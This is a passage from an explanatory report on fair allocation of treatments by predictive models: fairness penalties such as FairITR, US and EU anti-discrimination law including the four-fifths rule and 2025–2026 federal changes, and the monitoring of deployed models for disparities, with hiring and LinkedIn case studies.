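Marketers call a model of individual treatment effects an uplift model. *Responsible Uplift Modeling* (Idan and Li, 2025) gives a commercial example of the same problem. A company offers a grocery coupon to Black and white customers at equal rates, but the coupon is for an upmarket chain with few shops in Black neighbourhoods. Fewer Black customers take up the offer, and the company could exploit such differences on purpose while appearing neutral.

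Idan and Li's neural network predicts each customer's outcome with and without the offer. Its training loss adds a penalty of $\delta$ times the distance between the two groups' distributions of predicted outcomes. Penalising outcomes covers both unequal offers and unequal responses. They warn that if $\delta$ is too large, the predictions become so poor that the company can't tell what its policy will do, and the real disparity grows again.

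A more basic problem is that the penalty makes predicted outcomes more alike, which the model can achieve by predicting wrongly. In the invented course, A's students pass 10 percentage points more often than B's without tutors. A network that predicted equal pass rates would satisfy the penalty without changing who passes. A company should therefore use a held-out experiment to measure the gap in actual outcomes under the final rule.

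### Several treatments at once

Most of these methods assume a yes-or-no treatment. Chen, Qian and Chen (2026), in *FairITR*, train a neural network to choose among several, with two fairness terms in its objective:

$$\min_{\text{rule}}\;\max_{\text{adversary}}\; L_{\text{benefit}}+\alpha L_{\text{cov}}-\beta L_{\text{adv}} .$$

$L_{\text{benefit}}$ is low when the network recommends treatments that worked well for similar people. $L_{\text{cov}}$ measures how far the network's outputs vary with group membership. $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the error of a second model, the adversary, which predicts each person's group from the network's internal representation of them. The network is trained to make the adversary fail. If the adversary failed completely, the representation would contain no information about a person's group, so the recommendations couldn't depend on that group.

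Chen and colleagues measure disparity as half the sum of the differences between the groups' shares for each treatment. A disparity of 0.50 means that half of one group would need a different treatment for its shares to match the other group's. On their two datasets with more than two treatments, the results were as follows, with the best-performing rule that ignores fairness for comparison:

| Dataset | Rule | Good outcomes | Disparity |
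|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing emails, 64,000 customers, 3 options | Best rule without a fairness step | 18.4% | 0.50 |
| | FairITR | 18.3% | 0.05 |
| Stroke trial, 19,435 patients, 4 drug combinations | Best rule without a fairness step | 37.9% | 0.07 |
| | FairITR | 38.4% | 0.04 |

The email result has the same weakness as the Swiss one. Every method Chen and colleagues tried on that dataset scored between 18.2% and 18.4%, so the choice of email hardly mattered and requiring fairness could barely lower the score. The groups were customers who had and hadn't bought women's merchandise in the past year, at best a rough stand-in for a protected attribute. In the stroke data, the groups were patients in richer and poorer countries. FairITR's higher score there probably didn't come from its fairness terms, since removing both from the same network changed the outcome by less than 1%.

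The weights are also harder to interpret than a trade-off stated in passes. On the email data, raising $\alpha$ steadily reduced the disparity, though the loss of benefit grew above 2. Raising $\beta$ helped only up to 0.05. Beyond that it generally made the disparity worse, probably because training against an adversary is unstable. Chen and colleagues had to search for new values on each dataset, and a school governor or a voter would have no basis for choosing between a $\beta$ of 0.05 and 0.5. When there are few treatments and a manageable number of types of people, the linear program is easier to solve and to defend. A network like FairITR makes more sense when the records are too complex to sort people into types. Its users should then report the final rule's disparity and benefit in plain units, such as treatment rates and passes.

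## What anti-discrimination law permits

To measure a gap between groups, an organisation has to record which group each person belongs to. The most efficient ways to narrow the gap, such as ranking people separately within each group, also use that record to decide who gets a place. American law usually allows organisations to measure the gap but often forbids them from using group membership to decide who gets a place, at least when the groups are races or sexes. Ignoring the gap is also legally risky, because a rule that never mentions race can still be unlawful if it disadvantages one race without good reason. Since April 2025 the federal government has been trying to end that kind of liability, although Congress has not changed the main employment statute.

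### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers employers, unions and training programmes. It prohibits disparate treatment, or treating people worse because of their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It also prohibits unjustified disparate impact, where a neutral-looking rule disadvantages one of these groups more than others, even unintentionally. Idan and Li illustrate the difference with an imagined Amazon promotion. Excluding Black customers from a coupon offer would be disparate treatment. Sending coupons only to high-income households could have a disparate impact, because Black people are underrepresented in those households.

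The right legal claim against an algorithm can depend on where the problem came from. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Eboigbe on Code, Data, and Design in Algorithmic Discrimination*, 2026), the legal scholar Edwin Eboigbe links disparate treatment to rules that someone deliberately wrote into the code, and disparate impact to patterns that a model learned from skewed data. For design choices that nobody tested, such as which outcome to predict, he points to a less developed theory that the developer had a duty to investigate. The health systems that predicted patients' costs instead of their illness made such a choice.

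The Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact liability in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a case about a company that required a high school diploma and a passing test score for jobs where neither was significantly related to performance. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. A claim now has three steps:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
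3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

Lawyers disagree about how strict the "business necessity" standard is. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), argues that a practice only has to be rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose, and that aptitude tests and background checks are presumptively job-related. It is mainly concerned that a stricter standard pushes employers to balance their workforce by race, which the government may not constitutionally encourage. The office sees disparate impact only as a way to detect likely intentional discrimination. It relies partly on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court read the Voting Rights Act similarly.

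In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) replies that the law forbids only unjustified impact and protects every group, so it doesn't force employers to favour anyone. Burrows chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, from 2021 to 2025. She also argues that *Callais*, which concerned the deliberate use of race in drawing electoral districts, has little bearing on employment. As an example of what the doctrine achieves, she cites a 2021 case in which the EEOC won relief for women whom a trucking company had rejected because of a test, without evidence that the test was related to the job.

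The Office of Legal Counsel's reading is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where the Supreme Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The office answers that those findings were doubtful. Its worry about incentives is reasonable, though, since some employers have made race-based decisions for fear of a disparate-impact claim.

### The four-fifths rule

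In 1978 the EEOC and three other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which include a rule of thumb for spotting disparate impact. Agencies divide a group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group, and generally treat a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) as evidence of adverse impact.

To apply this to the invented course, suppose that the 10,000 students are employees studying for a qualification, that their employer provides the 2,000 tutoring places, and that groups A and B are races:

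| Policy | Treatment rates, A and B | Ratio | Extra passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum effect | 33.3% and 0% | 0 | 600 |
| Lottery among all strong responders | 26.7% and 10.0% | 0.38 | 580 |
| Middle policy (B's strong responders first, then A's) | 25.0% and 12.5% | 0.50 | 575 |
| Just enough places for B to reach four-fifths | 21.7% and 17.4% | 0.80 | 526 |
| Treatment parity | 20.0% and 20.0% | 1.00 | 500 |

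The middle policy clearly fails the test and treatment parity passes it, but neither result would settle a lawsuit. A low ratio only helps the worker with the first step of the case, and the employer can still justify the policy. The test also doesn't measure how an employer reached a ratio of 1. If the employer reserved 800 places for B, someone in A who lost a place could sue for disparate treatment.

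The ratio can also mislead. If an employer picks 10 of 40 people in one group and 2 of 20 in another, the ratio is 0.4, but selecting two more people from the smaller group would raise it to 0.8. Selection rates of 99% and 95% give a high ratio of 0.96, although the second group's members are five times as likely to be rejected. The Guidelines therefore allow agencies to discount large differences that rest on small numbers, and to act on smaller differences that are statistically and practically significant.

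The ratio between groups also depends on whether the employer counts offers or take-up. In the earlier example, 90% of A and 60% of B accepted an offer of tutoring, so equal offers led to take-up of 18% and 12%. The ratio of B's rate to A's is 1 for offers and 0.67 for take-up. Idan and Li would count the difference in take-up as disparate impact, even though people chose for themselves.

### Less discriminatory alternatives

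Developers can look for a less discriminatory alternative by training many models and comparing their accuracy and disparities. Two models can be equally accurate overall and still select groups at different rates, because they make different mistakes. Idan and Li present their fair uplift models as evidence that less discriminatory alternatives exist.

If the employer in the invented course gives every place to A, a worker in B could propose the lottery among all strong responders. The lottery selects people without regard to race, gives B 400 places and loses only 20 of the 600 extra passes. Under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer should choose the less harmful of two procedures if they are "substantially equally valid", and a 3% loss might meet that standard. The Office of Legal Counsel would require the alternative to work just as well, taking cost into account, and under its standard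 the employer wins if the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable.

Here it would be debatable. The lottery produces fewer passes only because A's strong responders gain 5 points more than B's. Even a trial of all 2,500 strong responders would estimate this difference with a standard error of about 5 points, so neither side could easily prove which policy was better. The worker has the burden of proof at this step and would probably lose.

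### How each use of group data affects legal risk

Using group data only for audits carries the least risk, because nobody's treatment depends on the data. Morgan Lewis' *EEOC Proposes Rescinding Employer Data Reporting Requirements* (2026) reports that in 2025 the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, warned employers not to use the demographic data they collect to facilitate discrimination. Her warning did not address whether they should collect it. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts statistics as one piece of evidence of intentional discrimination, but objects that the Uniform Guidelines effectively make employers examine nearly every practice for racial effects.

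The bigger risk is how an employer responds to an audit. New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters after white candidates did better than others. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city had no "strong basis in evidence" for thinking it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The Court added that, while designing a test, an employer may consider how to make it fair to everyone. It is therefore safer to audit a model on past data, before anyone's result depends on it, and to remove barriers such as inconvenient session times for everybody.

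Using group data in training but not in decisions is harder to classify. A fairness penalty on the training loss can produce a model that gives two people with the same record the same score, whatever their race. Defenders of the penalty can compare it to designing a fair test. But the Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance, and a penalty weight on a racial gap would be written evidence of that purpose.

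The office's sources for this point include Justice Samuel Alito's dissent in a case about Thomas Jefferson High School in Virginia. The school had adopted race-neutral admissions rules partly to make its intake more diverse. A federal appeals court upheld the rules in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024. The appeals court's ruling gives some support to designers who use group data only in training, but the Supreme Court has not endorsed its reasoning, and a school's admissions rules differ from a model's training loss.

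The purpose of using group membership probably matters too. The analyst who used it to remove confounding, then left it out of the final effect model, wanted correct estimates. Using it for that purpose is easier to defend than using it in a penalty meant only to narrow a racial gap, even though both methods use it at the same stage.

Group-specific thresholds and quotas carry the most legal risk. Since 1991, Title VII has explicitly prohibited employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests for different races or sexes. Methods that rank people within their own group, as Bearth and colleagues do when they adjust inputs, may violate the same rule.

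An employer that used the middle policy could face claims from both groups. To give places to all 500 strong responders in B, it passes over 500 people in A who would gain more, and it does so because of their race. People in B still get places at half the rate of people in A.

Maximising total passes can also be legally risky. If race is needed to predict that strong responders gain 30 points in A and 25 in B, allocating places by those predictions means turning people in B away because of their race. The accuracy of the predictions would not be a defence. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court held that an employer could not make women pay more than men into a pension fund, even though women live longer on average. A designer who wants to avoid disparate treatment therefore has good reason to keep the protected attribute out of the model that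 allocates places, but to include it in the model used for audits.

The Supreme Court has allowed some voluntary affirmative action plans, starting in 1979. At the end of June 2026, the EEOC rescinded its guidelines on such plans. Employers can no longer defend themselves by showing that they relied on the guidelines in good faith, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026). Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission of Affirmative Action* points out that the rescission did not make voluntary plans illegal or change the case law.

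### What federal agencies have changed since April 2025

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against disparate-impact liability. He directed all agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules that include such liability, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025). He also directed the attorney general to repeal or amend such rules issued under Title VI, the law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes, including most schools. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own Title VI regulations in December 2025.

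The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has removed the disparate impact doctrine from its credit rules, effective 21 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. Opponents have sued but did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that written arguments will continue into January 2027.

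In employment, the Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion on 9 June 2026. The opinion binds only the EEOC and is not a court ruling or a change in the law, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Workers can still bring their own disparate-impact claims in court (*DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, National Law Review, 2026). In July, the federal government's personnel office, OPM, removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its hiring regulations. In October, the EEOC voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on applicants' criminal records (Colvin, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, 2026).

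Agencies announced other changes only as proposals. In January 2026, the housing department (HUD, 2026) proposed removing its disparate-impact regulations and leaving questions of disparate impact to the courts. In July, the EEOC (2026) proposed ending employers' reports on the race and sex of their workforces. That would leave outsiders with less data for finding disparities, though employers could still collect their own.

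The EEOC also plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent the plan to the White House for review. The government's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, but the EEOC appears not to have issued the rule by early December. The National Law Review reports that, according to the EEOC, its action would not affect how other agencies apply the Guidelines. Anyone could still calculate the four-fifths ratio after the rescission, and Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep monitoring for disparate impact because they will still face liability for it.

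### State law

Several states still recognise disparate impact, and some have extended it to AI. Leung (2026) lists California, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among those that apply it to lending. California's regulations on automated decisions in employment, which took effect in October 2025, make an employer's testing for bias relevant to its defence. This gives employers a reason to audit. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, regardless of intent.

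State rules on disparate impact may face a federal challenge. The 2025 executive order told the attorney general to examine whether federal law overrides them, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*. An order alone can't repeal a state statute, so for now a national employer has to satisfy both federal and state law. An audit followed by changes that don't depend on anyone's race is probably the easiest to defend under either.

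### European Union law

In the EU, a designer may have trouble getting permission to hold data on group membership. The General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data on ethnicity, health, religion and certain other sensitive characteristics unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not on that list, so differences by sex and age are easier to audit.

Yet EU law also prohibits indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 applies when a neutral rule puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. The organisation can justify the rule only if the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. This test is stricter than the Office of Legal Counsel's version of business necessity. The directive covers education as well as employment, and it has no four-fifths rule.

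EU member states may allow positive action to compensate for disadvantages, but not every quota qualifies. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice rejected an automatic preference for equally qualified women. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a preference that left room to consider each male candidate's circumstances. Group thresholds that an algorithm applies automatically look more like the rule in *Kalanke*.

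The AI Act of 2024 created a narrow exception for bias checks. Article 10(5) lets providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in education and hiring, process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic data, would be inadequate. They must restrict access to the sensitive data, may not pass it to others, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

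The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of its rules for high-risk AI systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these rules, in some cases until December 2027. It also proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. Parliament and the member states could amend both proposals, so anyone planning to rely on the broader exception should check the final text before collecting sensitive data.

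## Tracking effects and disparities after deployment

A rule that meets its fairness criterion at launch may later stop meeting it, because different students arrive, the tutoring changes or staff apply the rule differently. Suppose a new cohort like the invented population joins the course each month, again with 2,000 places for 10,000 students. Suppose too that the law allows the middle policy, which gives 500 places to B's strong responders and 1,500 to A's. The school can count from its records who gets a tutor. To find out whether tutoring still works in B, it also has to leave a few eligible students without one.

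### What to record and decide in advance

For each student, the school should record the model's inputs, version and score, her probability of getting a tutor under the rule, whether the school offered her one, whether she attended and whether she passed. It should store her group separately so that auditors can use it without giving the model access. Schools can easily forget to record the probability, which is hard to reconstruct after someone updates the model. Recording it lets an analyst calculate doubly robust scores without having to estimate the propensity.

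The school should also choose the groups, outcomes and review dates before the first cohort arrives, for the same reason that researchers register their subgroups. Then it decides which results will trigger a review. These choices would be plausible here:

| What the school watches | Holdout needed? | How often | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of each group with a tutor | No | Monthly | More than 1 point from the planned rate |
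| Number of strong responders the model finds in B | No | Monthly | Below 400 or above 600 |
| Pass rate in each group | No | Monthly | A fall of 3 points |
| Effect of tutoring on B's strong responders | Yes | Every six months | Estimate below 20 points |

The last trigger follows from the school's penalty weight. Suppose the weight is $\lambda=240$, which gives B's students a 10-point advantage over A's in the ranking. A's strong responders gain 30 points from a tutor, so B's should keep their places as long as they gain at least 20.

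### Why effects need a holdout

Tutored students' pass rates alone can't show whether the effect of tutoring has changed. Suppose the pass rate among B's tutored students falls from 65% to 55%. The exam may have become harder, so that only 30% of them would pass without a tutor instead of 40%, while tutoring still adds 25 percentage points. Or the exam may be just as hard as before, and tutoring now adds only 15 points.

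A holdout is a small, randomly chosen set of eligible people who don't get the treatment. If the school tutors 450 of B's 500 selected students and holds out the other 50, the holdout's pass rate will be about 30% in the first case and 40% in the second. The estimated effect has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{450}+\frac{0.25}{50}}=0.075,$$

or 7.5 points, nearly all of it from the 50 untreated students. The change from one month to the next has a standard error of 10.5 points, so a fall from 25 to 15 has only a 16% chance of reaching significance. Between two half-years, the standard error of the change is 4.3 points and the chance is 64%. For the usual 80%, the school needs about nine months on each side.

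Comparing a half-year's estimate with a fixed trigger works better because only the estimate is noisy. With a 20-point trigger, the estimate will fall below it about 5% of the time if the true effect is still 25 points, and about 95% of the time if the effect has fallen to 15.

A bigger holdout detects changes sooner but withholds more help:

| Students held out in B each month | Standard error, one month | Months needed on each side to detect a 10-point fall | Passes B loses each month |
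|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10.3 points | 17 | 6.25 |
| 50 | 7.5 points | 9 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 5.6 points | 5 | 25 |
| 250 | 4.5 points | 4 | 62.5 |

When places are scarce, a holdout may not reduce the total number of passes. Under the middle policy, 500 of A's strong responders have no tutor. If the 50 places freed by the holdout go to them, A gains 15 passes and B loses 12.5, although the policy is meant to help B. The school could instead give those places to B's weak responders, which would keep B's tutoring rate at 12.5% but add only 2.5 passes.

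Strong responders in A already outnumber places, so the school needs no special holdout there. If it assigns the places by lottery among these strong responders, it can estimate A's effect each month by comparing winners with losers, with a standard error of about 2.5 points.

Withholding an AI tutor is harder to justify when every student could have it, because doing so doesn't free up help for anyone else. The school could instead start students on randomly chosen dates and compare early starters with late ones, but this works only for outcomes that appear quickly. Where going without help could cause serious harm, as when a missed court date leads to jail, an agency might compare people just above and just below its cut-off, though this measures the effect only on borderline cases. An organisation that wouldn't change anything in response to the results has no good reason to withhold help.

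### Experiments that adapt as they go

Adaptive experiments favour whichever treatment seems to work, so in a small group they may leave too few people on the others to reveal a mistake. Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Design for Contextual Experiments*, propose an algorithm called F-CTSD that guarantees each treatment a minimum share of every subgroup. For each new participant, it works as follows:

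1. Estimate the average result of each treatment in the person's subgroup.
2. Calculate the mix of treatments that would identify the best one soonest, subject to the minimum shares.
3. Assign the person at random according to that mix, with a small and shrinking amount of extra exploration.
4. Stop when the chance of naming the wrong best treatment, averaged over subgroups by size, is below a set limit.

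If the treatments are "tutor" and "no tutor" and the minimum share is 10%, the guarantee amounts to a holdout. It preserves the school's ability to measure effects in B, but it requires some of B's students to get the worse treatment.

In a simulation with ten treatments, ten subgroups and a minimum share of 1%, F-CTSD needed 170 participants on average. The same kind of design without the minimum needed 115, and spreading people evenly took 179. The average worst shortfall from the minimum share was 0.48 percentage points with F-CTSD and 0.81 without the minimum. The paper's abstract reports that F-CTSD cut fairness violations by 4.95%, but that number matches its saving in participants over even spreading. Gan and colleagues also prove that minimum shares can multiply the required sample by at most one over the smallest share, so a 10% minimum could require up to ten times as many people.

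The evidence is thin for planning a real programme. So few participants were enough because the simulated treatments differed enormously. The test on "real-world data" used records of COVID-19 trials, but measured whether a study had posted its results, not whether patients recovered. The stopping rule also offers little protection to small groups. With a limit of 5%, the algorithm could choose the wrong treatment every time for a subgroup making up 4% of participants. F-CTSD assumes that effects stay constant and stops once it has found the best treatments, so it can't replace a continuing holdout.

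### Tests that stay valid when repeated

If the school tested each month's new data at the 5% level, it would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Retesting the accumulated data every month would lower that chance to about 20%, but it would keep rising for as long as the checks continued. For a few planned reviews, a Bonferroni correction is the simplest solution.

An auditor who wants to check the results at any time needs a sequential test, which keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 5%. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) constructs such tests for group fairness, and they work even when the groups' results arrive at different times. For example, suppose an auditor starts with an imaginary £1 and repeatedly pairs a random student from A with one from B. If only the student from A has a tutor, the auditor's money grows by 40%. If only the student from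 B has one, it shrinks by 40%. Otherwise it stays the same.

If both groups have the same tutoring rate, gains and losses are equally likely, and the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most one in twenty. So if she reaches £20, she can report that A gets more tutoring, no matter how often she has checked. With tutoring rates of 25% and 12.5%, reaching £20 takes about 120 pairs on average.

### Disparities that pooled audits miss

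*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the largest published study of a deployed hiring algorithm, shows that an audit's findings depend heavily on its level of analysis. The study covers about 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. One vendor, pymetrics, screened all the applications. Applicants played online games, a model for each position converted their play into a score, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5. Employers were unlikely to consider the rest.

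Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest ratio to the white rate was 0.90, above the four-fifths threshold. The company's researchers had also found no serious disparity in pooled data.

Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position separately, wherever at least 30 applicants had reported their race. They counted adverse impact if a group's selection rate $s_g$ failed the four-fifths test against the most selected group's rate $s_h$ and the difference was statistically significant:

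$$\frac{s_g}{s_h}<0.8 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{s_h-s_g}{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)\left(\frac1{n_g}+\frac1{n_h}\right)}}\ge 1.96 .$$

Here $\hat p$ is the two groups' combined selection rate, and $n_g$ and $n_h$ are their numbers of applicants.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
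| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Extra recommendations at the most selected group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Pooling data across jobs hides these disparities when they run in opposite directions. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. If 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people applied for each kind of job, such a tool might recommend 600 Black and 450 white applicants for warehouse jobs, and 300 Black and 500 white applicants for finance jobs. The overall recommendation rates would be 45% for Black applicants and 47.5% for white applicants, a ratio of 0.95, but the ratio for finance jobs would be 0.6. New York City requires bias audits of hiring algorithms, but the city's example calculation appears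 to merge all of a vendor's data in this way.

The vendor tried to remove bias from every model it built, so a check before deployment evidently wasn't enough. The study can't show whether employers could justify the disparities, and it doesn't include final hiring decisions.

#### The opposite risk

Testing hundreds of positions produces false alarms. Bommasani and colleagues limited these with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which controls the expected share of flags that are false alarms. With $m$ tests, it sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most its rank times $0.05/m$, and flags that result and all those before it. This is less strict than the Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of even one false alarm.

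| Group | Positions flagged without the correction | Positions flagged with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Asian | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 1.9% | 0.5% |

After the correction, the evidence of widespread adverse impact on Hispanic applicants mostly disappears, while most of the flags for Black applicants remain. Some of the discarded flags may still reflect real disparities, because a position with few applicants can't produce strong evidence. The measure also leans slightly towards finding disparities, since in a position with few applicants, the group with the highest selection rate often has it partly by chance. A company with many sites could use the corrected list to decide where to act and the uncorrected list to decide where to collect more data.

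#### Rejection everywhere

Some patterns appear only across employers, so no single employer can see them in its own data. Among people who applied to ten positions, the vendor's models rejected 4% from all ten, more than would be expected if the decisions had been independent. In an earlier experiment with 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, rejections looked independent.

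Bommasani and colleagues also ran 939 real applicants through 495 of the models. At least 52 models recommended each applicant, so nobody was unsuitable for every position. But applicants would have had to apply to about 25 related positions, instead of 10, to bring their risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%. Only the vendor, or a regulator with the vendor's data, could monitor this risk.

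### How LinkedIn has monitored its experiments

LinkedIn has published unusually detailed accounts of monitoring for unequal effects. Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness through Experimentation*, describe a monthly review of every experiment on the site. They compare treated and untreated users on the Atkinson index, a measure of inequality that economists use for incomes:

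$$A_\varepsilon=1-\frac{\left(\frac1n\sum_i x_i^{1-\varepsilon}\right)^{1/(1-\varepsilon)}}{\frac1n\sum_i x_i}.$$

Here $x_i$ might be a user's number of visits, and $\varepsilon$ is how much the company dislikes inequality. If one user visits once and another nine times, the index at $\varepsilon=0.5$ is 0.2, so a company with that $\varepsilon$ would accept 20% fewer total visits if they were spread equally. The team contacts the owners of the experiments with the largest effects on inequality, asks whether the effect was intentional and often recommends a closer look.

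They found that changes with no average effect often helped some users and hurt others. LinkedIn cancelled one promotion for this reason. But instant alerts about new jobs helped people with weak professional networks most.

The index needs no group labels, so it can detect divisions that nobody thought to track, but it is a bad choice for pass-or-fail outcomes. At $\varepsilon=0.5$, it equals one minus the overall pass rate, regardless of who passes. The policy that gives B nothing would therefore score as more equal (0.48) than treatment parity (0.49).

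A later system, Every Member, compares named groups. Friedberg, Ambler and Saint-Jacques (2022), in *Representation-Aware Experimentation*, define a statistic that for two groups with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ simplifies to

$$D=\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\mu_1+\mu_2}\right)^2 .$$

The system sends an alert when an experiment changes $D$ by a statistically significant amount after a Bonferroni correction. $D$ measures relative gaps, which can shrink while percentage-point gaps grow. In the invented course, a treatment that raised A's pass rate from 50% to 61% and B's from 40% to 50% would widen the gap from 10 to 11 percentage points but lower $D$ from 0.012 to 0.010.

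In 2021 LinkedIn ran more than 100 experiments to make the site more valuable to members, and excluded 2% of members from all of them. A shared holdout like this measures the combined effect of many small changes. That autumn, the holdout comparison triggered an alert about gender. A search over 15 characteristics suggested that the changes brought inactive men back to the site while inactive women visited less. By January 2022 the difference had faded, though the estimates were still in the same direction. Friedberg and colleagues think later changes to the site probably helped. Chance could also explain part of the fading, because the system flags results that look extreme, and these tend to shrink when measured again.

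More recent information comes mostly from LinkedIn's replies to critics. Some women reported that their posts reached far more people after they changed the gender on their profiles. LinkedIn told AFP that its algorithms do not use gender as a ranking signal. According to TechCrunch's *OK, what’s going on with LinkedIn’s algo?*, the company says it uses demographic data only for testing, such as checking whether posts by different creators compete equally. Results could still be unequal, since other characteristics can act as proxies. An outside audit, *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (2026), found that candidates from some demographic groups had less stable positions in recruiters' search results from day to day.

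### When later outcomes count

A disparity that looks fixed on the day of the decision can cause trouble later. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, study a bank that lends according to credit scores. If $\pi_g(x)$ is the share of group $g$ with score $x$, $\tau_g(x)$ is the chance that the bank lends to them and $\Delta(x)$ is the average change in a borrower's score, then the group's mean score changes by

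$$\Delta\mu_g=\sum_x \pi_g(x)\,\tau_g(x)\,\Delta(x).$$

"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" simulates lending using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. Repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, so a loan helps a borrower on average only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, a profit-maximising bank lends only to applicants with at least an 80% chance of repaying, and its loans don't harm borrowers on average. Under treatment parity, the bank must lend to both groups at the same rate, which depends mostly on white applicants because they make up 82% of the simulated population. The bank then lends to so many Black applicants with a poor chance of repaying that their group's average score falls.

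If a default costs ten times what a repaid loan earns, the bank lends much less to begin with, and parity does not cause that harm. Equal opportunity causes no fall in either case. Replacing the parity constraint with a penalty leads to the same kinds of result. Parity is more likely to help if the bank has been underestimating Black applicants' scores.

The harm can occur only if a treatment can leave people worse off, which tutoring in the invented course never does. The model also covers only one round of lending, in which a refusal has no effect on the applicant's score. Still, the model gives a concrete mechanism for Card and Smith's worry about equal loan approval rates. Liu, Dean and colleagues suggest directly maximising the disadvantaged group's later scores while limiting lost profit. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) puts the later outcome into the training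 constraint. Both approaches require someone to keep recording outcomes long after the decision.

#### People who leave and models that go stale

Decisions can also change who remains in the group being measured. The survey *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) describes models in which a group's future size depends on how many of its current members stay. Suppose every student has the AI tutor, and half of B's weak responders stop using it. The average effect among B's remaining users rises from 7.5 to 9.4 points, although nobody gains more than before and about 88 fewer B students pass. Monitoring should therefore cover everyone who was eligible at the start, including those who quit.

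Drift is a change in the people, the records or the treatment after a model is trained. If a new attendance system made the school's records less informative, half of the students the model selects in B might be weak responders. The average effect among the selected students would then be $0.5\times25+0.5\times5=15$ points, the same fall as in the earlier example, even though the tutoring hadn't changed. The holdout can't show whether the selection or the tutoring is at fault. Comparing the model's current inputs with its training data may show this, and it requires neither outcomes nor a holdout.

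### Missing group data

Comparing groups requires knowing who belongs to each. In the hiring data, race was missing for 60% of applicants. Bommasani and colleagues didn't try to infer it, and they expect their analysis undercounted adverse impact, partly because positions with fewer than 30 known cases dropped out of the analysis. The rates could also be too high or too low if people who report their race differ from those who don't.

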